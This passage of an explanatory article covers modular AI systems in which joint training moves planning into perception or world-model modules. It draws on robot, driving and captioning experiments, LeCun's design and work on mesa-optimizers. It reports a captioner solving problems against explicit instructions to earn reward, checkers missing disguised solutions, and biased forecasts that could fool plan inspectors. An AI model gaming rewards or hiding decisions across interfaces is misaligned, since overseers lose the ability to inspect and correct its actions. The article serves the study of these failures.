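# Modular AI systems and capabilities that appear in the wrong module

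## Modules, interfaces and training signals

A modular AI system divides its work among modules, each with an assigned job, its own parameters or code, and defined inputs and outputs. The channel between two modules is called an interface. It has a format, such as a list of nearby pedestrians with a position and speed for each, and a limit on how much information may cross it. In many robots and self-driving cars, one module turns camera or laser readings into a description of the surroundings, another predicts how the surroundings will change, and a third picks a route.

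Engineers like this arrangement because they can test a part alone, replace it without rebuilding the rest, and look at what passed between the parts when something goes wrong. These benefits depend on the assumption that each module does its assigned job and no other important one. Training can break this assumption because most modules today are neural networks, which learn their skills from data, and a training procedure can reward one network for a skill that the designers assigned to another. A misplaced capability is a skill found in a module that nobody assigned it to.

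Three claims about misplaced capabilities need separate evidence: that training rewards the misplaced skill, that a network learns it, and that the result is dangerous. People who worry about these capabilities tend to conflate the claims, but a network can fail to learn a skill that training rewards, and a learned skill can be harmless.

### LeCun's six modules

In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a modular design that much of the later discussion uses as its example. The design was a plan for a machine that nobody had built.

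The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals. It should pick out the small part of that state that matters for the task.

The world model fills in facts that perception missed and predicts how the world will develop, often given a sequence of actions. LeCun describes it as a kind of simulator and considers its design and training the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

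The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost. It then sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors, and the cycle repeats.

Three more modules support these. The cost module computes a single number that measures how bad a state is. The designers fix one part of this module, and the other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the fixed part. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts all the other modules to suit the current task.

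In one round of deliberate action, perception turns an observation into a state $s[0]$, and the actor proposes actions $a[0], \dots, a[T]$. The world model computes the states that would follow, one at a time, by $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$, and the cost module adds up their costs, $F = \sum_t C(s[t])$. The actor changes the actions to make $F$ smaller and repeats this until it finds a sequence with a low $F$. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that the main difference here is that the machine learns its predictive model from data.

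The procedure is slow and ties up the agent's only world model, so LeCun adds a shortcut. The system plans the slow way, and a separate policy network then learns to produce the same actions directly from the state, without simulation. LeCun describes the skill as being "compiled" into a reactive policy. His design therefore already duplicates a skill, but does so deliberately and within the actor.

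The usual reason for separating prediction from decision, given in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), is that a model of how the world works can be reused for many tasks, so the machine doesn't have to relearn the dynamics from scratch when it gets a new goal. That benefit depends on the world model staying neutral between goals.

### How an error signal reaches a module

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. For each parameter, the computer calculates how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the calculation on new data, often millions of times.

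Now connect two modules. A perception network with parameters $\theta$ turns a sensor reading into a description $z$, and a planner turns $z$ into an action. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ measure how badly the action turned out. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope for the perception network:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

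The factor $\partial L_{\text{task}} / \partial z$ travels backwards across the interface. It measures how the task loss would change if the description were slightly different, not whether the description is true. An accurate description usually helps the planner, so changes that reduce the loss often make the description more accurate too, but this is not guaranteed.

Designers can train the pair in three ways, and the error signal that reaches perception is different in each.

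Developers can train the modules separately. Perception then has its own loss, which compares its output $z$ with labelled facts such as the true positions of pedestrians, so only errors in $z$ affect its training.

In joint training, also called end-to-end training, both modules learn from the final task's score, and the signal in the formula above passes back through the interface. Many designers also keep the labelled loss, so the perception module receives a weighted sum of the two signals.

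The remaining option is joint training with a stop-gradient on the interface, which lets the description pass forward but stops error from passing back. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) formally defines the stop-gradient as $\mathrm{sg}(x) = x$ when the network computes its output and $\nabla \mathrm{sg}(x) = 0$ when the computer calculates gradients. So the planner adapts to perception, while perception learns only from its own labels.

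*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes one robot built in all three ways. Its perception module reads laser scans and outputs up to ten possible people, each with a confidence score, an estimated position and velocity, and the uncertainty of both. A navigation module then drives the robot through simulated crowds. All three versions started from the same kind of perception module, which had about 20 hours of training on labelled simulations, but differ in what happened after that.

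| Training of perception during navigation learning | Error signal that reaches perception | Robot reached its goal | Share of path more than 0.5 m from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Navigation score and labelled people | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| Joint with stop-gradient | Labelled people only | 94.9% | 88.2% |
| Frozen | None | 95.1% | 87.9% |

Joint training made only a small difference, increasing the robot's distance from people by about two points and reducing its success by about one. In a test with more space, all three versions reached the goal at least 99.8% of the time, and the jointly trained robot again kept the most distance. Van Der Meer and colleagues suggest that the navigation signal may lead the perception module to focus on the people who matter for the route. That may be right, but the scores measure the whole robot's behaviour and would look the same if the perception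 module had learned to do a little of the navigation module's job.

A stop-gradient also does not fully isolate the perception module. The robot's navigation module still determines where the robot goes, and therefore which scenes the perception module learns from.

Designers can block gradients on some connections and leave others open. *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a driving system with an image encoder, a predictor that forecasts future scenes in the encoder's internal format, and a planner that uses both. The planner's error updates the encoder, but a stop-gradient keeps that error from updating the predictor. Wang, Gu and colleagues feared that the predictor would otherwise become an extra part of the planner and forecast less faithfully.

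Wang and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that also blocked planning error from the encoder. Letting planning error reach the encoder raised the driving score, a composite of safety and progress, from 88.6 to 89.9. But the forecasts matched their targets less closely, with cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, falling from 0.838 to 0.759. Wang and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output became somewhat less predictable in exchange for keeping information useful for driving. The drop is hard to interpret, though, because the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the same encoder and so changed along with it. Forecasts of the car's own motion and navigation command improved. The comparison shows only that the final task's error changes what an upstream module represents, not that the encoder plans.

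### Planning, look-ahead and incentives

Planning means choosing an action by evaluating the consequences of possible action sequences. LeCun's actor plans explicitly. It proposes sequences, the world model simulates them, and the cost module scores them.

Look-ahead is weaker than planning. A system using look-ahead represents future steps and uses them to choose the present one, without a full search over alternatives. For example, a driving network uses look-ahead if it changes lanes now because it internally represents a left turn two streets ahead, even if it never compared that turn with another route. A purely reactive policy neither plans nor looks ahead, but it can behave just like a planner if it learned by copying one, so good behaviour is poor evidence of how a system works internally.

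Hard-coded optimization is search that designers program themselves. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible moves and can use learned networks to judge them. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. Look-ahead alone does not make a network a mesa-optimizer. Designers know where hard-coded search happens and what it optimizes because they wrote it, but they may not know either of these things about a mesa-optimizer.

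A training incentive exists when a little of some behaviour improves the training score and more of it improves the score further. The improvement must be gradual because gradient descent takes small steps. If a skill improves the score only once it is complete, there is no slope to follow. An incentive also requires a route for the error signal to reach the module, and a stop-gradient removes the direct route. Even when both conditions hold, the network may be too small to learn the skill, or it may first learn an easier trick that achieves the same score.

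### A skill that moves, a skill that doubles, and a leak

When a robot's perception module begins to do some planning, the planning may have moved there from the actor, or both modules may now plan. If it has moved, perception produces descriptions that almost determine the action, and the actor simply reads the action from them. The difference shows when engineers switch off the actor's search. If both modules plan, the robot may still act quite competently because its perception module continues to plan.

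Leakage is information that crosses an interface in a module's output beyond what that output is supposed to mean. For example, the last decimal places of a pedestrian's coordinates might happen to vary with the colour of the traffic light. Leakage requires no skill from the module, and it can be harmless. It can also be how a misplaced skill takes effect, since a perception module that plans must somehow get the result across the interface.

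A module's activity can contain information about a task even if the module cannot perform that task. Wang and colleagues froze their encoder and predictor and trained a probe (a small model that reads a given quantity from a network's internal activity) to recover the path an expert driver would take. The probe's average error was 1.55 with forecasts from their planning-trained system, 1.83 with forecasts trained for predictive accuracy, and 2.31 with the current image alone. The planning-trained forecasts therefore hold more readable information about a good path. But even a picture of a bending road holds information about where a driver will steer, so the presence of this information is not enough to show that the predictor can choose a path. Wang and colleagues also caution that the probe does not prove that the planner relies on this information.

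### Why it matters where a skill sits

Engineers aim their safeguards at the module that is supposed to hold the skill. In *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) was optimistic about LeCun's design because it has the actor plan explicitly and the world model only predict. If the modules keep to those roles, people can read a plan before the machine executes it and reject any plan that passes through a catastrophic state. They would first have to decode the world model's internal states, which Vendrov thought feasible but at least one commenter on his post thought close to impossible.

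Inspecting a plan works as a check only if the displayed plan determines what the system does. A world model that has come to prefer one route might forecast a smooth trip along it whatever the traffic. An inspector would then approve the plan because it looks sensible given those biased forecasts. Tests can also miss such preferences. For example, a set of labelled photographs measures whether a perception module names objects correctly, but not whether it favours a particular destination for the robot. Permission checks can fail too, since a rule that only the actor may open doors does not stop a perception module from getting a door opened through what it reports.

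Some safeguards work regardless of which part of a network chose the action. Before Van Der Meer and colleagues' robot moves, a fixed rule restricts its speeds so that its next position cannot overlap any obstacle in the latest laser scan. When they added this rule to a plain end-to-end network with no separate perception output, and also changed how the network represents actions, collisions with obstacles fell from 12.6% of runs to 1.5%. The rule works because avoiding obstacles is easy to specify and to check at the last moment, which is true of few other things people want from a planner.

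Vendrov ended his post with the open question of how clean the lines between the modules will be. He thought the world model or the configurator might start learning implicit policies (rules for action that nobody assigned to them), depending on the training and especially if it is end-to-end. That would undermine the inspection he had just praised.

A commenter objected that LeCun's paper never says that the system trains end-to-end. Vendrov agreed and corrected the post, but still partly suspected that it does, for two reasons. The world model is differentiable with respect to the cost, which suggests that it isn't trained purely on prediction. He also thought the configurator can hardly learn to adjust the other modules unless they all spend some time adapting to one another.

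LeCun's text allows both readings. He trains the world model mainly on prediction, but he also writes that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". During planning, the gradient adjusts the proposed actions without changing any parameters, whereas during learning it can change the parameters of the modules it passes through. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed the configurator's construction and training among the parts still to be defined.

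Other commenters disagreed about how strong the pressure would be. One argued that a system that already contains an optimizer would face little pressure to develop another. Someone replied that every module can do its own job better by optimizing something, but neither cited an experiment.

### Interfaces during training and at deployment

When training pushes modules to develop a capability that belongs elsewhere, designers can supply that capability from outside through a controlled interface. The capability might be search, memory or a tool, and the designers decide when the system can use it and what training signal passes through the interface. Whether this reduces the pressure on the modules to develop the capability themselves depends first on when the interface is available.

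An interface that is present during training can change what the network learns, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters to suit whatever help the interface provides. Adding an interface to a finished system leaves the parameters unchanged and only controls which outputs get through, which tools respond, and when.

The driving system of Wang and colleagues allows a rough comparison between planners trained with and without forecasts. In a simplified version of the system, a planner trained with forecasts scored 89.4 when it also had them while driving. With its parameters fixed and the forecasts replaced by zeros, it scored 88.0. A planner that never had forecasts scored 88.9, which is 0.9 higher. That gap is well above the spread of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues found when they retrained their full system from different random starting points.

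One explanation is that the planner with forecasts learned less anticipation of its own, which is the hoped-for result if the forecasts are meant to relieve the pressure to learn it. A simpler explanation is that the planner never saw a row of zeros in training, and unfamiliar inputs worsen performance. The scores are consistent with both. They do show that training made the planner dependent on the channel, which a switch added afterwards could not have done. Similarly, if a network has already learned to find routes, removing its route-finding tool at deployment does not remove that skill.

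## How a shared objective rewards planning in the perception module

As before, perception turns a sensor reading $x$ into a description $z$, and the planner turns $z$ into an action $a$. Call the two modules $f$ and $g$, so the whole system computes $a = g(f(x))$. In joint training, the signal that passes back across the interface is itself a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial z}$$

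The second factor, $\partial a / \partial z$, is the slope of the planner as it currently works, flaws included. If the planner handles true descriptions badly, the product pushes perception towards whichever false description would make this planner act better. Nothing in the training signal keeps $f$ to its assigned job. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) makes the same point about large neural systems. Designers suggest a role for each module through the structure they build, but joint training does not enforce it, and networks are so hard to interpret that it is difficult even to check whether a module is playing its role.

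The error signal reaches $f$ whenever $g$ is differentiable, meaning that small changes in the description produce small, calculable changes in the action. Many planners contain steps without a useful slope, such as picking the smallest number in a list, where a slight change to the numbers usually leaves the pick unchanged. *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways around this. Engineers can replace the hard pick with a soft one that weights the options by how good they look, or keep the hard pick and estimate a slope by sampling. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they lead to high reward, doesn't need a slope through the planner at all. So if the task's score is also perception's reward, it still shapes perception even when the planner is written in ordinary code.

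### Two doors

In this example with invented numbers, a robot must choose between two doors. The left door is 3 cells from the goal in a straight line but 11 cells by the shortest path, because a wall is in the way. The right door is 5 cells away by both measures. The perception module is meant to report straight-line distances, and the planner picks the door with the smaller reported distance.

With true reports of 3 and 5, the robot goes left and needs 11 steps. If perception reports path lengths instead, the planner receives 11 and 5, and the robot goes right and needs 5 steps. Moving path-finding into perception therefore improves the training score by 6 steps.

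Suppose the designers add a penalty worth $\lambda$ steps for each cell of reporting error. Reporting the full path length puts the left door's number off by 8 cells, which is worthwhile only while $\lambda$ is below 0.75. But raising that number from 3 to just over 5 also changes the choice, and the penalty is just over $2\lambda$, so distortion is worthwhile while $\lambda$ is below about 3. A moderate penalty thus leaves the incentive to find paths in place but reduces the distortion to a small increase in a number that still looks like a straight-line distance.

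In a single room, perception could produce that bump by always overstating the left door. If the training rooms have walls in different places, perception has to either compute which door has the longer path or use a cue that usually goes with one, such as a lot of wall near the door. The score rewards either method, as long as the cue is good enough.

The gain of 6 steps doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the distortion, because this planner makes a hard choice between the doors. Suppose the planner instead chooses the right door with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(d_L - d_R)})$, where $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the reported distances. The expected number of steps is then $11 - 6p$. With true reports, $p$ is about 0.12, and each extra cell added to the left door's reported distance initially saves about 0.63 steps. The saving per cell rises to 1.5 when the two reports are equal. Training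 therefore favors distorted reports, since even a small distortion reduces the expected number of steps and a larger one reduces it further.

The soft planner also changes the effect of the penalty. A large enough distortion now improves the score when $\lambda$ is below about 1.2, but gradient descent starting from true reports moves towards it only when $\lambda$ is below 0.63. Between those values, the first small step away from true reports makes the score worse, so a perception module that starts with true reports keeps producing them.

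Many training targets penalize the square of the error. A squared penalty has zero slope at the true value, so any steady pressure moves the report at least slightly away from it. If the penalty is one step per squared cell and only the left door's report can change, that report settles about 0.4 cells too high, which barely changes the robot's choice.

If the planner has a map of the walls and a full search over paths, it sends the robot right whatever distances perception reports. The robot then needs 5 steps with or without path-finding in perception, so the gain from that path-finding falls to zero. The search needs the map because it can't recover a path from two straight-line distances.

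Search takes time and energy, though. Suppose each search counts as 2 extra steps, and the planner can skip it when the reports already settle the choice. The total is then 7 steps with an accurate perception module and 5 with one that reports path lengths. This restores a gain of 2, and the least-penalized distortion improves the objective while $\lambda$ is below about 1. If the planner always searches, the 2 steps are added either way, and nothing is gained by computing path lengths in the perception module first.

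The shared objective rewards planning in the perception module when the planner is weak or its search takes a lot of compute, provided that the interface can carry the result and perception's own target doesn't constrain its output enough to prevent this. Perception also needs spare capacity to learn to plan. The interface condition is the hardest to remove by design, because a choice between two doors takes only one bit and almost any useful description has room for one more.

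### A planner that can't look far enough

Karkus and colleagues tested a case similar to the example of the two doors. Their system builds standard planning algorithms into a neural network, so the task's error passes back through the planner to the models it uses. In their smallest example, a robot on a tiny grid must walk around two puddles to reach an apple, which takes six moves. The planner looks only four moves ahead, so it can't find the route even with a perfectly accurate model of the grid.

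Joint training solved this by making the world model predict, wrongly, that one move to the right would carry the robot two cells. A four-move plan then covered the whole route in the model's predictions. The robot actually moved one cell at a time, and it walked the route correctly.

Karkus and colleagues then trained robots to cross simulated buildings on a 19-by-19 grid, giving each robot a complete map and its location. They trained the models either for accuracy or jointly to imitate an expert's routes, and tested each version in 500 new buildings.

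| Limitation built into the system | Reached the goal, models trained for accuracy | Reached the goal, joint training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Planner looks only 25 moves ahead | 59.0% | 97.8% |
| One motion model for every location, ignoring walls | 34.2% | 100% |
| Both | 33.2% | 95.0% |

When neither the planner nor the motion model was limited, joint training had no benefit, and the average route was 32.8 steps in both versions. With a short-sighted planner, the jointly trained world model again predicted that actions carry the robot farther than they do. With a crude motion model, the part that estimates rewards learned an exaggerated penalty for collisions, which kept the robot away from walls that the motion model ignored. With both limitations, the world model merged a turn and the following move into a single step.

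The same pattern appeared when near-optimal planning was slow. When the robot had to work out its own location, a near-optimal solver reached the goal every time but sometimes needed more than five minutes of computing. A faster combination of a location tracker and a simple planner reached it in 63.8% of trials with separately trained models and 99.6% with joint training. The simple planner tended to keep the robot still because its calculations treated any action as enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. Joint training corrected this by adding a large penalty for standing still. *QMDP-Net* (2017) had already found that networks built around the same approximate planning method sometimes outperform the method itself.

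These experiments are good evidence that joint training moves part of a planner's work into neighbouring modules, because Karkus and colleagues could inspect the altered predictions directly. The shift was modest, since the world model took over some of the chaining of steps but the planner still compared routes and chose one. The planning algorithm was fixed, so training could correct errors only by changing the models. If the planner had been able to learn, it might have improved instead.

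### Captioners that solve the problem

Gou, Chen and colleagues found a more complete takeover in a system whose modules communicate in English, described in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025). A vision-language model, the captioner, takes a diagram and a maths or science question and writes a caption. A separate text-only language model, the reasoner, reads the question and the caption and works out the answer. During training, the captioner received a reward of 1 if the reasoner's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reasoner didn't change, and no gradient passed through it.

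The captioner began to solve the problems even though its instructions twice told it not to answer the question. The share of its outputs that contained a real caption fell rapidly.

Gou and colleagues responded by subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the reasoner got the right answer from an output with no caption. The share of outputs with captions then stayed above 95% for the first 150 training steps, and the system's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 52.2% to 53.2%. The penalty is small, but the captioner can easily avoid it by writing a caption and a solution in the same output. It then receives the full reward, so it still has an incentive to solve the problem.

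They also tried a stricter rule that penalized any trace of a solution. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, lower than with no penalty. Their explanation is that an accurate description often contains the answer. If the question is what time a clock shows, a good caption gives the time. In such cases there is no natural boundary between perception and reasoning for a rule to enforce.

Gou and colleagues checked 400 outputs from the captioner trained with the milder penalty. They judged 381 valid and 19 invalid, and the invalid ones were mostly solutions presented as captions. The automatic checker wrongly flagged only 2 of the valid captions but passed 5 of the invalid ones. One of those 5 began with a line introducing a description of the image, then derived the circumference of a circle. Gou and colleagues call the checker highly accurate. It is for valid captions, but it missed about a quarter of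 the invalid ones, though 19 examples are too few to estimate that share precisely.

This is direct evidence that a module will do another module's job when the reward favours it, even against explicit instructions. It's weaker evidence that training creates a new skill in the wrong module. The captioner had just spent 200 training steps learning to solve the same kind of problem itself, so the reward only had to bring out an existing skill. A small perception network that outputs object positions would have to learn the skill from scratch.

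Gou and colleagues also varied the reasoner that produced the reward. The weakest of the three reasoners led to overlong captions that even contained wrong solutions. Captions averaged about 153 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the strongest reasoner and about 654 with the middle one. This fits the two-door example, where perception gains less from planning when the planner is better.

The middle-strength reasoner gave the best final accuracy, 53.2%, compared with 51.9% for the weakest and 51.3% for the strongest. Gou and colleagues suspect that the captioner learned to leave out details because the strongest reasoner could succeed without them. If so, a strong downstream module reduces the pressure on the perception module both to solve the problem and to perceive well. Three reasoners are too few to establish this, and they differ in more than strength.

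### Is it more efficient to mix the modules?

People who expect modules to take on each other's functions usually argue from efficiency. A perception module has to leave out most of the scene, and what it can safely leave out depends on the goal. A description that must serve every possible goal includes detail that the current task never uses. A module that sorts the world by what matters to the current task can be smaller and faster, but its categories then contain part of the decision. Separate modules may also repeat work. For instance, perception may trace where a corridor leads in order to recognize it, and the planner may then trace it again.

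Shibata (2017), in *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, argues against dividing the system at all, because designers would have to understand the whole function before deciding what should pass between two modules, and they usually don't. He prefers a single network that learns everything from sensors to motors by reward. In one of his group's experiments, an agent learned to catch a moving object that often became invisible, without being programmed to predict the object's motion. Shibata says it is difficult to mark the boundary of each function in such a network. The tasks were simple, and he acknowledged that his group had not yet seen multi-step thinking emerge this way.

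Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models in multi-step reasoning. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveys a broad move from systems in which outside scripts handle planning, tools and memory to single models that learn all three from final outcomes. It describes the scripted systems as more modular and somewhat easier to interpret, but rigid when circumstances change. The move suggests that combining these functions in one model improves results on the tasks developers measure. It is weaker evidence about networks that designers train separately and then connect, because most of the older systems in the survey were handwritten procedures wrapped around a language model.

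Despite the efficiency argument, designers can train perception on its own targets and accept some loss of performance. In the two-door example, perception then reports 3 and 5, and the robot takes 11 steps until somebody improves the planner. Separate training stops the shared objective from rewarding planning in perception, although perception's own targets might still reward it.

How much performance is lost by training the modules separately depends heavily on the planner. In the hardest task of Karkus and colleagues, the robot had a camera and a map that left out the furniture. The most successful system with separately trained modules reached the goal in 89.6% of trials, while a jointly trained one reached it in 99.4%. With a complete map, separately trained vision feeding the slow near-optimal solver succeeded in 98.4% of trials, almost level with the 98.8% of a jointly trained system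 whose planner needed little computation. The designers could therefore keep the modules separate and avoid most of the extra failures by using more computing time. For the robot with the laser scanner described earlier, the success rate did not fall when a stop-gradient protected its perception module, although the robot stayed slightly closer to people.

Karkus and colleagues also tried a looser interface. Their vision module normally reported three yes-or-no facts about the cells in front of the robot. When they let it send 16 numbers with no assigned meaning, the average successful route on the complete-map task fell from 36.3 to 34.4 steps. They attribute this small gain to faster localization, since a camera image shows more than three cells. The gain therefore needn't involve any planning in the vision module, but with unlabelled numbers an engineer can no longer check for planning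 by comparing the module's output with the facts it's supposed to report.

Karkus and colleagues note that jointly trained models are less reusable. For example, a world model that has learned to predict two-cell moves would mislead a planner that looks far enough ahead, so upgrading the planner means retraining the model too.

### Where joint training failed

The efficiency argument also depends on joint training working, but Glasmachers built small systems in which it didn't. One was based on the board game RoboRally. A robot commits to five moves in advance, choosing each from four actions, on a map with 24 reachable states. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 25 reach the goal. A world model learns what each action does, and an action selector chooses the five moves by following the slope of the reward that the world model predicts.

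When the two modules learned together for 10,000 episodes, the system succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot quickly settled on turning, which avoids negative rewards. Either module learned without trouble when the other was already in place or when random actions supplied the data. The joint runs failed because the selector needs a good world model to plan with, and the world model needs the selector to visit enough of the map.

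In another experiment, Glasmachers stacked copies of a tiny module that only had to pass its input through unchanged. Each extra module multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, 8 of 10 runs hit a limit of a billion gradient computations without succeeding.

None of these modules took over another's job. In the RoboRally system, the world model learned only from observed outcomes, so the action selector's error never changed the world model's parameters. The experiments show that what training rewards can differ from what a network learns. A shared score can favour a solution that gradient descent never reaches, whether that solution is the one the designers intended or one that puts a skill in the wrong module.

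Glasmachers's 2017 examples are also toy systems, which he openly called contrived. Two years later, Karkus and colleagues successfully trained four connected modules together. But they trained the vision module alone first and worked through a series of increasingly difficult tasks, which is close to the structured training Glasmachers had called for.

### Giving each module its own credit

A shared final score doesn't show which module caused a failure. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and it remains hard even for systems whose modules communicate in readable text. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites a finding that automated methods for tracing failures in systems of several AI agents identify the decisive step in only about a third of failed runs, even with a full record of each run.

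In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on maths questions with diagrams, rewarding it only for correct final answers. On one benchmark, this cut perception errors by 7.6% and reasoning errors by much more. They then split the work between an observer, which writes a caption, and a solver, which answers the question. They rewarded the solver for correct answers and the observer for how often the solver succeeded with its caption. Perception errors fell by 39.2%.

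This separates the credit, but the observer's reward still depends on the final answer, so the easiest way to earn it is to put the answer in the caption. Miao and colleagues identify this as a key failure mode and use another language model to cancel the observer's reward when a caption reveals the answer.

The solver could also take over the observer's job. If it received the image too early in training, it tended to ignore the caption and read the image directly, which weakened the observer's training signal. Withholding the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps raised average accuracy from 47.2% to 49.6%. In this system, a single network plays both roles under different instructions, so the results are more relevant to dividing rewards between roles than to using modules with separate parameters.

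Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, test perception with a "blindfolded" reasoner, a text-only model that receives the question and the written observations but not the image. If that model answers correctly, the observations count as sufficient, and training reduces their share of the penalty when the main model's own reasoning then goes wrong. But observations that contain a finished solution would pass as easily as an accurate description, so the test can't by itself detect reasoning in the observations. The method's instructions reserve the observations for extracting information, and a length limit discourages long ones, but a short answer would satisfy the limit.

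Designers can also combine a local score for each module with the shared one. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) found that this combination beat either score alone for a group of agents that manage memory together. But the local score has to measure the right thing. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) found that training one component of an automated trading system directly on its own target improved its predictions but didn't preserve the quality of the resulting decisions. In a separate test of risk control, giving the module that estimates future value a target for each component led to larger portfolio losses than giving it a single overall target.

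## Perception and prediction modules trained on their own targets

Separate training removes the shared objective's reward for planning, but a module's own target may still reward it. A module that predicts human behaviour has to forecast the actions of people who plan. A perception module that controls its camera has to choose where to look, and one with limited computing time has to choose what to compute. If a module's outputs influence the data engineers later use to score it, it can raise its score by changing that data.

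### Forecasting people who plan

Suppose a module forecasts where pedestrians will walk. Extending each person's current motion works well for the next half second, but over the next twenty seconds the module does better if it guesses where a person wants to go and works out how they would get there. As long as the improvement is gradual, training the module on its own target encourages this reasoning.

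The module then has a model of somebody else's planning, which is different from choosing actions for the robot. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses how, in language models, predicting someone else's planning could turn into planning. People write with long-term aims, so a model that predicts their text well probably contains machinery for long-term optimization, even if it only uses it to predict the next word. Later training might repurpose that machinery, and Hubinger and colleagues think reinforcement learning makes this especially likely. They describe a model that at first predicts how a very helpful agent would respond, until training strips away everything except that agent's core optimization process.

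This is a conjecture about large language models, presented without an experiment. If it is right, it matters for designers who train modules separately and then jointly, as Karkus and colleagues did with their vision module. Training on the prediction target would already have produced most of a planner, so joint training would not have to build one from scratch.

### Choosing what to examine next

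Active perception is when a system moves or aims its sensors to perceive better. Suppose a robot must report the serial number of a part that lies in one of four closed boxes, and it has time for two looks. If it opens two boxes at random, it finds the part half the time. But a label on the wall names the right box, so a robot that uses one look to read the label and the other to open that box always finds the part.

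Reading the label is useful only for its effect on the second look. An accuracy score therefore rewards choosing the first look for its consequences, which is planning over a very short sequence of actions.

Reading the label increases the robot's reward only if the robot follows the label often enough. A robot that reads the label and then opens a random box succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignores the label. If it follows the label with probability $q$ and otherwise opens a random box, it succeeds with probability $0.25 + 0.75q$, which exceeds 50% when $q$ is above one third. When $q$ is lower, training discourages reading the label, although the robot still learns to follow the label whenever it does read it. As in Glasmachers's RoboRally system, the two halves of the skill, here reading the label and following it, depend on each other.

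Planning where to look belongs in the perception module if the designers gave that module control of the camera. The division between perception and planning becomes less clear when the whole robot must move to get a better view, because a perception module that can request a better view then influences the route. Using a fixed pattern of views prevents this but reduces accuracy somewhat.

A predictor faces a similar choice about how to use its own computation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of predicting what will appear on an internet forum tomorrow. No predictor can model the entire world in detail, so it has to work out which parts matter and focus its computation on them. The researchers think every competent predictor will probably need some planning or optimization to do this, which would make it a limited mesa-optimizer.

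A prediction module could be dangerous in two ways. If it searches over possible programs for solving a problem, it might find and run a harmful one. It might also start to treat the outside world as another resource for making predictions. A small perception network with a fixed sequence of calculations is unlikely to do either.

### Guessing what has already happened

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes (2021) argues in detail that a world model trained only on prediction error will stay a world model. He had in mind a world model that is one part of a larger agent with its own planner and learned values. He expected the agent as a whole to be dangerously misaligned by default.

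He starts by distinguishing prediction from what he calls postdiction, which is guessing something that has already happened but that the guesser hasn't seen. The language model GPT-3 learned by guessing the next word of text, most of which people had written years earlier. No guess could change the word, so training didn't reward guesses for influencing the answer.

Byrnes contrasts postdiction with training on real predictions, using the example of a passenger who boards a train at 8:00 and predicts an early arrival. When the train arrives late, at 9:15, the passenger goes back to what they knew and thought at 8:00 to work out how they should have predicted better. Byrnes thinks people and machines rarely learn this way. He argues that a system trained on postdiction still becomes good at prediction because, as it learns, surprises become less frequent and it anticipates them further in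 advance.

Byrnes's argument also depends on the training method. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss that the designers wrote down and $F(\theta)$ the loss that the computer records. The two can differ if running the network corrupts the computer's memory. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating gradients, computes $\nabla f$ from the designers' formula, so it does not favor keeping or improving a way of corrupting the recorded loss. Trial and error compares recorded losses, so it would keep and refine any corruption that lowered them.

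### A stock price that follows the guess

Postdiction loses its protection if people act on the guesses before the answer is settled. In Byrnes's example, a system keeps guessing the price of a stock while people secretly watch its guesses. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall, because they don't like betting against stocks. The system is therefore rarely wrong when it expects a rise but often wrong when it expects a fall, so it gradually stops predicting falls.

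This can happen without any planning. Suppose the price rises on 50% of days if nobody buys and on 90% of days if people do, and people buy whenever the system puts the chance of a rise above 50%. The system moves its estimate towards the frequency it observes. An estimate of 45% drifts up towards 50%, and a short run of rising prices pushes it above 50%. People start buying, the price rises on 90% of days, and the estimate climbs to 90% and stays there. The system's average log loss, which penalizes confident wrong guesses, falls from 0.69 to 0.33.

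The system has changed the world and improved its score, but at no point did it compare the effects of different guesses. Researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the distribution of data that appears after somebody deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a piece of data $z$, the average loss after deployment has a gradient with two parts:

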